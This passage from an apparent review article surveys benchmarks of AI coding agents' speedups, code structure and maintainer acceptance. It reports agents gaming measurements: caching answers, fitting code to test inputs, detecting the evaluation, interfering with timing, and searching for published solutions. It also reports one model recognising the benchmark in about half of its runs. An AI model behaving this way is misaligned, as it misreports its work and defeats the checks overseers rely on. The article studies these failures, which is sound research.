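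Models may also have scored higher because they had memorized the experts' patches, which are public. Shetty and colleagues argued in 2025 that this was unlikely because scores were low, but that argument is weaker now that models solve over 40% of the tasks.

### Where agents fall short

The most detailed studies of failures cover models from 2024 and 2025. These models often had trouble finding the bottleneck, the part of the program that takes most of the time. Ma and colleagues found that over 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited, even though the agents often had the right file open. Even when Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini a description of the expert's strategy and the files to change, it solved only 5.7% of the GSO tasks in one attempt. Much of the difficulty was in low-level code. With ten attempts per task and no such help, o4-mini solved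 21.4% of the tasks that needed only Python and 4.0% of the rest.

Agents also tended to make shallow fixes. They added caches, which store earlier results for reuse, and "fast paths", which skip the general calculation in special cases. In one task from the pandas library, the expert avoided a slow data conversion and achieved a 20.5× speedup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut for data without missing values and achieved 2.3×. Others tried compiler settings that the project already used.

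Many agents settled for the first improvement they found. In SWE-fficiency, they could take 100 actions, but those that did worse than the expert typically stopped after 30 to 50. Shetty and colleagues saw the same pattern in GSO, where three quarters of runs ended before 100 steps even with a budget of 200 or more. o4-mini did better with several short attempts than with one long one, solving 8.8% of tasks with the best of eight 50-step attempts and 2.0% with a single 400-step attempt.

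Some patches broke the program. In SWE-fficiency, the share of patches that failed tests ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45% for GPT-5 mini. One agent made a pandas grouping operation much faster by having it return its input unchanged, which gave incorrect results.

Even a correct speedup can add technical debt. Ma and colleagues describe agents that replaced a shared function for the entire program, or added caches that later developers would have to keep up to date, while experts made smaller, local changes. They give examples but no counts. Still, the examples show the risk of judging code by speed and tests alone, since neither measures the extra maintenance work.

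The expert did not always do better. In one GSO task, the expert added a simple check to the code that reads image files, while o4-mini rewrote the code to read only the essential information. With that rewrite, the work grew in proportion to the number of frames instead of the square of that number.

Newer agents have closed much of the gap. Chen and colleagues pooled ten submissions on the 450 tasks that had passed their machine check. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 tasks, and at least one beat the original code on 449. On the 66 tasks where none matched the expert, the best patch typically reached 85% to 88% of the expert's speedup, and about half of these patches used the same general type of optimization as the expert. The remaining weakness seems to be a lack of thoroughness more than a lack of ideas. Taking the best of ten submissions overstates the agents'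 ability, since no single submission did this well.

### Gaming the measurement

A patch can lower the measured time without making the software faster in normal use. To estimate how often this happens, Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 compare agents' patches with the experts' patches and the tests, and took the majority of several verdicts. On average, GPT-5 judged that 30% of a model's attempts on GSO gamed the benchmark, and that 18% of attempts did so while passing the correctness tests. Some patches stored answers for reuse, some fitted the code to the test data, and others removed features or interfered with the evaluation. These rates depend on GPT-5's judgment, though Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the flagged patches by hand while tuning the system.

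Ma and colleagues found similar behavior while developing SWE-fficiency. Some agents wrote code that detected when it was running inside the evaluation, or that reused results from one timed run in the next. The researchers added checks that reject such patches. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a small benchmark of 12 tasks, also concludes that a large speedup is unreliable evidence by itself, because it may come from a measurement error or a shortcut that helps only on the visible test.

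GSO requires a patch to reach 95% of the expert's speedup, which filters out many crude tricks. It also averages speedups across workloads using the harmonic mean, which keeps a large gain on one workload from hiding a slowdown on another. For example, a patch that makes one workload 1,000 times faster and another ten times slower has a harmonic mean speedup of 0.2, but a geometric mean of 10. The GSO leaderboard now also has a "hack-adjusted" score that removes detected gaming. The 44.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 appears to be the ordinary score, so it may include some gamed successes.

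Epoch AI's *GSO* page reprints the prompt, which tells agents to make general improvements and not to optimize only for the inputs in the script. Some agents fitted their code to those inputs anyway, so a missing instruction can't fully explain this behavior. Training that rewards measured results would plausibly encourage it, but none of these studies tested this by varying the training.

### Ability and default behavior

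Leading models can often match an expert when asked to speed up existing software. If they write needlessly slow code at other times, inability is unlikely to be the main reason. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because an agent asked for speed receives a script that reproduces the slow operation and can time each change. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers usually have to find the slow operation themselves.

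Kadam tested the same 13 current models on tasks that asked for faster code and on different tasks that didn't. On the tasks that asked for speed, efficiency scores closely tracked general ability. The models' pass rates on DeepSWE, a benchmark of repository work, had a correlation of 0.95 with their GSO scores and 0.98 with their SWE-fficiency scores. On EvalPerf and Mercury, whose short problems didn't ask for speed, scores had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.15 with pass rates on programming contests. This is what we would expect if stronger models become better at optimizing code but don't do so by default.

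The contrast may have other causes. GSO, SWE-fficiency and DeepSWE all require an agent to find its way around a large project, so an agent that can't do this will fail all three. Three of the 13 models scored near the bottom of every agent benchmark, which raises the correlations between those benchmarks. EvalPerf and Mercury often use inputs too small to show that one program is faster than another, which lowers their correlations.

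Kadam also tested four models on the same short problems with and without an instruction that named the desired qualities, including efficiency. With one attempt per problem, the instruction lowered all four models' EvalPerf scores by 0.2 to 5.7 points. A general request for good code evidently works less well than a specific goal and a way to measure progress.

No published study appears to have given the same models the same repository task both with and without a request for speed. Researchers could test this directly by asking agents to add a feature to a project, timing the result, and then asking them to make their code faster. The closest evidence is the revision experiment in DSEffi-Bench, in which two models made their own data-science programs considerably faster after seeing how long each line took. The experiment can't show whether asking for faster code would have been enough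 without those timings.

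## Laboratory measurements of code structure

Researchers judge the structure of AI-written code by using static analysis to compare its complexity, duplication and warnings with those of human-written code. As in the speed benchmarks, the model writes the code without human help.

### Human and AI versions of the same function

*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared human and AI versions of 507,044 Python and Java functions from 16,928 open-source projects. DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder each wrote a version from the function's docstring, the short description at the top of a function, and its first line, which lists its inputs. A third AI version, written by ChatGPT in 2023, came from an existing collection. The researchers checked every version with static analysis tools, Pylint for Python and PMD for Java. They switched off the rules on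 formatting, naming and documentation, and counted everything else the tools flagged as a defect, including code smells.

| Author | Python functions with a defect | Java functions with a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 55.5% | 34.3% |
| ChatGPT | 38.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 27.2% |

Neither the human code nor the models' code had consistently fewer defects overall, but the kinds of defect differed. Human Java code had many functions with too many branches. In human Python code, 47% of the defects were violations of a single rule against using parts of a class that its author marked as internal. Experienced programmers often break this rule on purpose. The models more often left debugging output in the code or ignored some of a function's inputs. Qwen2.5-Coder's Python code contained 213,264 unused inputs, probably because the model copied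 the list of inputs it was given and then wrote a function body that didn't need them all.

The AI versions were also much shorter. Human Python functions averaged 12.7 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 4.0, compared with 6.9 lines and 2.5 for ChatGPT's. The defect comparison therefore depends on whether defects are counted per function or per line. In Java, ChatGPT's code had fewer defects per function than human code (0.73 to 0.91) but more per 1,000 lines (86 to 68). In Python, ChatGPT's code had fewer by both measures, but when the rule about internal parts was excluded, it had more per 1,000 lines (91 to 63).

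The researchers never ran the functions, so nobody knows how many of the short ones fully perform their task. A follow-up, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), suggests that the models left out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. A docstring of about 25 words rarely mentions these, so the setup may have encouraged short code.

The follow-up added 280,518 functions in C and calculated the Maintainability Index, a composite score that falls as code gets longer, denser and more branched. Code from the three older models scored 7 to 10 points higher than the human-written code. Improta and colleagues don't take this as evidence of better code, because shortness alone raises the score, even when a function is short because something is missing.

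They also tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 functions that the older models had handled poorly. Its versions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. The tools found 933 defects in its code and 947 in the human code. Security warnings remained more common in the model's code, affecting 30% of its functions and 23% of the human ones. Half-length functions seem to have been specific to older models, and on single functions a recent model's code is structurally close to human code.

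### Why single tasks hide bad structure

Suppose two programmers each write a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. One writes the rules for Python directly into the main search loop. The other puts them in a component clearly separated from the loop. Both tools pass the tests, and the first is probably shorter, so it may even score better in static analysis.

The customer then asks for JavaScript and C++ support, later for searches that match the structure of the code, and finally for Go, Rust and Java support. Each time, the second programmer adds a component, while the first has to work out what the existing loop does and change it without breaking it. Testing the programs only after the first request would not have revealed this difference.

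Benchmarks built from real repositories, such as SWE-bench, have a related weakness. Human developers have already chosen the architecture, and each task ends after one change, so the agent never has to build on its own earlier design decisions.

### How SlopCodeBench works

The search tool is one of 36 problems that Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) wrote by hand for the benchmark *SlopCodeBench*. They divided the problems into 196 stages called checkpoints, with three to eight in each problem. The agent starts with an empty folder and builds a program to the first specification. At each later checkpoint it receives a new specification and must extend its own program.

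The specifications describe only what a user of the program would see, such as its commands and output, and leave the internal design to the agent. The agent sees some examples but never the tests or their results. It starts each checkpoint with no memory of the previous conversation, so it has to understand its earlier work by reading the code. The problems can be solved in any programming language, but the published experiments use only Python.

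The benchmark reports three solve rates. A checkpoint is strictly solved if the program passes all its tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, so an uncorrected mistake at the second checkpoint can spoil the strict result for the rest of the problem. A checkpoint is solved in isolation if the program passes the new tests, and core-solved if it passes the tests of the main features.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict rate (14.8%) and the highest rate in isolation (28.1%), while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest core rate (67.3%). No model solved a whole problem from start to finish. The rates are low partly because the researchers dropped draft problems that leading agents could solve in one go.

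### Measuring erosion and verbosity

The benchmark's two measures of structure don't depend on whether the program works. Structural erosion is the concentration of complexity in functions that are already complex. Each function f first gets a "mass" from its cyclomatic complexity, CC, and its number of lines of code, SLOC:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

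erosion = (mass of functions with CC > 10) / (mass of all functions)

Take a small search program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_rules | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| print_match | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| search_files | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |

Only search_files has a complexity above 10, so the erosion is 72 / 100 = 0.72. Suppose that supporting JavaScript takes three more conditions. If the agent adds them to search_files in 13 more lines, its mass grows to 15 × 7 = 105 and erosion rises to 105 / 133 = 0.79. If the agent instead puts them in a new 16-line function with a complexity of 4, erosion falls to 72 / 116 = 0.62.

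The cutoff makes the measure unstable for small programs. If search_files had a complexity of 10 instead of 12, the program's erosion would be 0, although a reader would hardly notice the difference in the code.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines that break a rule or belong to a clone) / (all lines)

The paper describes 137 rules for wasteful patterns, such as a needless check for an empty list before a loop. A line that breaks a rule and also belongs to a clone counts once. In a 200-line program with 60 wasteful lines and 30 cloned ones, of which 10 are both, verbosity is (60 + 30 − 10) / 200 = 0.40.

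Neither measure directly shows that a program is hard to change. Orlanski and colleagues tested whether erosion at one checkpoint predicted results at the next. Erosion had almost no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.02) and a correlation of 0.17 with its cost. Changing the cutoff or the weight given to function length made little difference. The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 for pass rate and 0.50 for cost.

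Improta and colleagues found something similar for single functions. In human-written Java code, cyclomatic complexity had a correlation of 0.49 with the number of defects, but only 0.13 after they controlled for length, because longer code has both higher complexity and more defects. High erosion is therefore a sign of the tangled structure that experienced programmers try to avoid, but the benchmark hasn't shown that it made the agents' later work fail.

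### What happened as the programs grew

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts at a problem, and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last. The complexity of the most complex function in each program rose from an average of 27.5 to 69.0.

One of Claude Opus 4.7's programs shows how this happens. The problem, called forge, is to write a command-line tool that manages computing resources. At the first checkpoint, the program's main function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used a standard Python library to read the user's options. By the eighth, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches, when it could have written one helper function for all seven.

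The rise in verbosity came almost entirely from agents repeating code that was already there. Duplication grew by 96% over the course of a problem, while the density of wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3%.

The average cost of a checkpoint also grew 2.2-fold from start to finish. A longer program takes more reading however tidy it is, and the later specifications may be harder, so the increase is not necessarily due to technical debt.

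### Comparison with human repositories

Human projects also become messier with age, so Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories. They took up to 30 versions of each, 13,667 in all.

| Measure | Human repositories | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Erosion rose over time | 53% | 77% |
| Verbosity rose over time | 68% | 75.5% |

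The agents' code had twice the erosion and 2.3 times the verbosity of the human code. The human figures come from the latest version of each repository, while the agents' figures are averages over all checkpoints. Popularity doesn't explain the gap, since hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub scored about the same as major ones. But verbosity rose in human projects nearly as often as in the agents' programs, so the agents' code stands out more for how verbose it is than for becoming more verbose.

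Erosion also grew faster in the agents' code, by 0.0264 per checkpoint, compared with a median of 0.0053 between sampled versions of a human repository. I would not put much weight on this comparison, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while a human commit may fix one line in a large one.

The levels aren't fully comparable either. The agents wrote command-line tools and web services, which tend to have a lot of branching in one place because they handle many commands and options. Many of the human repositories are libraries with many small functions, which lower the erosion score. The verbosity rules also favor the human code, since the researchers based them partly on wasteful patterns they had seen agents write.

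Some duplication is also deliberate. The popular machine-learning library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.451, slightly above the agents' average, because its developers keep separate files for each family of models. The study did not have human programmers work through the same 36 problems, which would have been the best comparison.

### Asking for cleaner code

The standard prompt in these experiments tells the agent to write a program that fully meets the specification and adds, "That is all you need to do." This addition comes close to telling the agent not to bother with anything else, so the prompt is hardly neutral.

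Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts on three models. The "anti-slop" prompt asks for clean code and lists habits to avoid, including very large functions, heavy nesting and needless checks. The "plan-first" prompt includes most of the same list and tells the agent to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then improve its structure. The table gives averages over all checkpoints.

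| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strictly solved | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% | $0.83 |
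| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% | $1.61 |

With the anti-slop prompt, erosion fell by a third to more than a half. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.21, well below the human repositories' 0.34. The models can evidently write code with a much flatter structure, but they only do so when asked.

The improvement came with a lower strict solve rate in five of the six comparisons. GPT-5.5's rate fell by over a third, from 14.8% to 9.2%, but that is only 11 fewer of 196 checkpoints solved, and some of the drop could be chance. The rate for core features barely changed with the plan-first prompt, so the losses were mostly in less central requirements.

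The prompts made the programs start cleaner but did much less to stop the decline. The code usually got worse at a similar pace, by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, except with GPT-5.4 and the anti-slop prompt, where it improved from start to finish.

The wording of the prompts may contribute to the decline in code quality. From the second checkpoint on, the anti-slop prompt tells the agent to focus only on adding the new features, which discourages it from reorganizing older code. But quality also declined under the plan-first prompt, which calls for restructuring at every checkpoint, so the wording can't be the only cause.

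### Two model families

With the standard prompt, successive models from OpenAI and Anthropic moved in opposite directions:

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Solved in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.73 | 0.50 | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.46 | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 28.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 20.9% |
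| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 20.9% |

Newer models in both families solved more checkpoints, but OpenAI's code became better structured while Anthropic's became slightly worse. Better test results evidently don't ensure better structure. The slight worsening from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 could easily be noise, but the improvement from GPT-5.2 Codex to GPT-5.5 is too large to dismiss.

The model families also had different faults. In a blog post about Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, Orlanski wrote that Opus produced duplicated, sprawling code, while Codex created too many layers of abstraction. Both still wrote enormous functions. When GPT-5.4 came out, Orlanski reported that it improved on every measure of quality but failed more tests.

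### Current models

On November 21, 2026, the benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, listed several newer models but not yet GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before and during its work.

| Model | Effort | Erosion | Verbosity | Strictly solved | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 0.56 | 0.16 | 16.3% | $3.87 |
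| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 0.70 | 0.23 | 14.8% | $1.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 0.66 | 0.38 | 14.3% | $3.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.50 | 0.24 | 12.8% | $4.17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.70 | 0.35 | 14.3% | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 0.47 | 0.24 | 13.3% | $7.91 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% | $1.51 |

The split between the families has not lasted. GPT-6 Astra has more erosion than GPT-5.5 at either setting, while Claude Opus 5.5 has less than Opus 4.7. Solve rates have hardly moved since GPT-5.5, whereas progress has been rapid on benchmarks that ask agents to speed up existing software.

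Effort made a large difference for some models. At extra high effort, Opus 5.5's erosion was 0.50 instead of 0.70, but the run cost four times as much and solved slightly fewer checkpoints. The difference was much smaller for GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model (0.75 to 0.79). A user who picks a cheaper setting may get worse structure from the same model without seeing any drop in test results.

The verbosity figures need more caution than the erosion figures. Snorkel AI still defines verbosity as the paper does, but now lists 205 distinct rules instead of 137. The verbosity score for GPT-5.5's run has also changed, from 0.269 on Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* page in June to 0.319 now, which matches the paper. The run's erosion score stayed at 0.494.

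One column of the current leaderboard also can't be right as labeled. It lists the share of lines that break a rule as 0.826 for GPT-6 Astra at extra high effort. Astra's verbosity score includes all of those lines, so it should be at least 0.826, but it is 0.158. Until Snorkel AI explains the discrepancy, Astra's very low verbosity score is weak evidence that its code is unusually concise.

The leaderboard doesn't list the prompts either. GPT-5.4 appears three times, with scores that match the three prompts in the paper. Its run with the anti-slop prompt has the lowest erosion on the board, 0.280. A reader who didn't know about the prompt would conclude that GPT-5.4 writes far better-structured code than any newer model.

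### The model, the tool or the prompt

No person rushed the SlopCodeBench agents or approved their work carelessly, so haste and weak review can't explain why the code's quality declined. The remaining possible causes are the model, the software that runs it as an agent, and the prompt.

The tool a model runs in appears to have little effect on the structure of its code. Orlanski and colleagues ran a few models in more than one tool with the standard prompt. Kimi K2.5 had an erosion of 0.71 or 0.72 in all three of its tools, and GLM-5.1 had 0.71 in one and 0.70 in another. The gaps in structure between model families therefore probably come from the models. The tool did affect whether the code worked, since GLM-5.1's core solve rate was 40.3% in the first tool and 20.4% in the second.

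The prompt clearly affects the level of erosion, but improvement from an added instruction is consistent with both explanations of the faults. The continued decline under better prompts points more towards the model, though this is a narrow test, with only two prompts on three models from one company. None of these experiments varied the training reward.

The comparison with human code is the weakest point, because the humans did different work. Another benchmark, *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), partly addresses this. It gave agents an old version of a real Python project and had them develop it until it passed the tests of a later version. The project's own developers had already taken it from the old version to the later one, so their code provides a direct comparison.

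On the tasks that the agents completed, 15 of 20 models did better than the developers on Pylint's score, which largely reflects conventions such as line length and naming. All 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index, on which the older models had beaten human programmers at writing single functions. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the reversal is what one would expect if models have trouble extending existing code rather than writing new code.

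### Regressions during long maintenance

SWE-CI also recorded regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Its original version has 100 tasks, each covering an average of 233 days and 71 commits of real development. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* used a published release of SWE-CI with 226 tasks. Each SWE-CI task runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round, one agent studies the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them.

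Most models avoided regressions entirely on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, did so on more than half. For 12 of the 20 models, regressions became more frequent in later rounds. Chen, Xu and colleagues suspect that the agents solved the easy requirements first and then resorted to trial and error on the hard ones, so worsening code structure may not have caused the increase.

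*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, tests how well agents work continuously on one codebase. It groups the commits of seven open-source projects into 98 larger goals, many of which depend on earlier ones. Leading models scored over 80% on isolated tasks, but the best score was 38% when each agent had to build on its own previous work.

The agents added features steadily but failed to protect the features that already worked. Bugs from early goals spread to later ones until progress stalled. This doesn't prove the code was badly structured, because an uncorrected bug can block later work even in a well-structured program. Deng and colleagues found that agents did better when they explored the code before changing it and tested their changes methodically, while those that skipped testing or relied on blind trial and error failed sooner.

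## Developers reviewing and extending AI-written code

Static analysis can't show whether a program's maintainers would accept the code, so some researchers have asked experienced developers to judge AI-written patches. The developers rejected many that had passed every test. Other researchers have timed developers building on code that someone had written with AI help, and found no clear sign that it slowed them down.

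### Would maintainers merge patches that pass?

In March 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared the test results of SWE-bench Verified with the opinions of people who maintain its projects. Four active maintainers took part, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, proposed changes that a maintainer checks before merging. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

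Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were too strict. Those 31 covered 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one problem. METR therefore assumed that maintainers would not merge any patch that failed the tests.

The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally do, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They could not run the project's automated checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them the patches had passed tests. As allowances for the models, METR also deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers not to demand new tests.

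Reviewers disagree with one another, so some rejections say more about the reviewer than the patch. To estimate this noise, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's merge rate by this figure:

adjusted merge rate = merge rate / 0.68

A model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

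Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all attempts. They would have merged roughly 39% of the AI patches that passed, compared with 68% of the human ones. METR also estimated the task length at which a model's chance of success fell to one half. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes of human work if success meant passing the tests, but about 8 minutes if it meant a merge.

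The 68% baseline is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't account for this uncertainty. A simple calculation puts the true figure between 55% and 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end and 30 at the high end, so a gap remains across this range. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches and may simply have been strict.

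The comparison with human patches is also unequal. Human contributors usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it, and the 47 human patches were finished versions, whereas the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do, and expects better prompting would fix many of the problems.

### Bad code and broken code

The maintainers' main reason for each rejection was that the patch did not solve the problem, that it broke other code, or that its code quality was too low, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The first two reasons describe bugs that the tests missed, so code that works but is badly written accounts for only part of the 24-point gap.

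The reasons maintainers rejected patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude 4 Opus had few additional merges, and improved mostly in that more of its patches now passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

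Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. This could mean companies were improving what tests measure faster than what maintainers want, as the training explanation predicts. But the evidence is weak, because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release.

### FrontierCode: rubrics written by maintainers

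Hiring maintainers to read every patch from every new model would be slow and expensive. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark meant to record maintainers' standards once and apply them automatically. The team works at Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin.

More than 20 developers wrote the original 150 tasks, based on 36 open-source projects they maintain. Each task took over 40 hours. The agent receives a short description and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The agent does not see the maintainer's rubric, a weighted list of criteria.

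Ordinary tests check whether the patch works. Other checks are less usual:

- The grader runs the agent's own new tests on the old code, where they should fail. A test that passes there can't detect the problem it is supposed to cover.
- It checks whether the patch stays within certain files and a maximum size.
- A language model reads the patch and scores it on questions that the maintainer wrote, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.
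- If a valid solution uses different function names from the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to fit.

Some criteria are blockers, which a patch must meet for a maintainer to agree to merge it. They cover correctness and can also cover speed, scope or design. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Each model attempts each task five times at every effort setting, and Cognition reports each model's average score at its best setting. If two of the five attempts fail a blocker and the others score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.48, although 60% of the attempts passed every blocker.

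One task shows how a blocker can detect a fault that has no effect on a program's current output. It asks the agent to create a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of longer warnings but sent the remaining lines straight to the error stream. All the lines currently end up in the same place, so users see the right text. If a developer later changes the function to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen.

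### The newest FrontierCode scores

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions also change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Scores fell for all eight models that Cognition compared:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Points lost | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 | 54.6% |
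| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 22.7 | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 26.1 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 24.6 | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 | 44.2% |

These percentages include partial credit, so Claude Opus 5.5's 45.5% is not the share of its patches that maintainers would merge. They also depend heavily on the number of blockers per task. A model that meets each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others, clears all of them on 60% of tasks with ten blockers but on only 49% of tasks with fourteen.

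The scores also don't measure maintainability alone. Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the prompt didn't mention. A patch that misses the second place is incomplete, but its code can still be clean.

It's also unclear how well people would do. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because the review process found subtle errors in the original. Some merged human patches might therefore fail the rubric. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of merged human patches, so a perfect score is probably the wrong standard.

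### Do model graders agree with maintainers?

Cognition has a commercial interest in how buyers compare coding models, and it keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. Outsiders therefore can't check the rubrics. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page lists the results but takes them from Cognition's own data. In Cognition's favor, the stricter version moved its own model, SWE-2, down from third to sixth of the eight.

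The larger uncertainty is how reliably the language model grades style and design. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark, meaning it accepts wrong solutions less often. But they don't report how often the model's grades match a maintainer's judgment of the same patch.

As a precaution, each task's author wrote four solutions of varying quality to confirm that the rubric could tell them apart, tried to get a bad solution past it, and tried to write a good solution that it would wrongly reject. The grader also answers narrow questions, which is easier than deciding whether to merge a patch. But these checks test the rubric only on solutions its author thought of, and agents may write code that is bad in ways the author didn't foresee.

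Even perfect agreement between the grader and the author would not be enough to validate the grader, because another maintainer of the same project might disagree. A better check would be to have several maintainers judge a sample of agents' patches without seeing the scores, then compare how closely the grader agrees with them to how closely they agree with one another.

### Basic and tasteful solutions

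Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the AI data company Snorkel AI, reports a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" one, which also counts a taste judge's score and the design preferences in each task's rubric. The newest scores Ehrenberg gives are from July 7, 2026, and cover models that companies have since replaced. The last column is the tasteful rate divided by the basic rate.

| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Tasteful share of basic |
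|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |

All four models often produced working code that fell short on design. The models differed greatly, which suggests that how companies build them affects design quality separately from correctness.

The benchmark's results also call for caution because agents sometimes looked for the published solution. An agent that finds the human solution will probably score well on taste. Fable 5 showed signs of detecting that it was in a benchmark in 49% of the runs that Snorkel AI examined, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5. Snorkel AI now restricts internet access and excludes the 12 of 100 tasks on which any agent successfully cheated.

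Anthropic's models did better than OpenAI's models of the same period in reviews by METR's maintainers and on the original FrontierCode and Senior SWE-Bench. SlopCodeBench's structural measures showed the opposite, with much lower erosion for GPT-5.5 than for Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks differ, but the conflicting results suggest that reviewers respond to things other than branching and duplication, such as whether a patch fits the surrounding project.

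### An experiment on extending other people's code

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tried to observe the trouble that code causes later, rather than rely on reviewers' predictions. They published their plan before collecting the data, which prevented them from choosing a favorable analysis afterwards. Of the 151 people who finished the experiment, 95% were professional developers.

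In the first phase, participants added a feature to RecipeFinder, a recipe website written in about 2,500 lines of Java. Those who liked working with AI assistants used them, and the others worked without them. Of the solutions that passed the acceptance tests, 39 were AI-assisted and 37 were unassisted.

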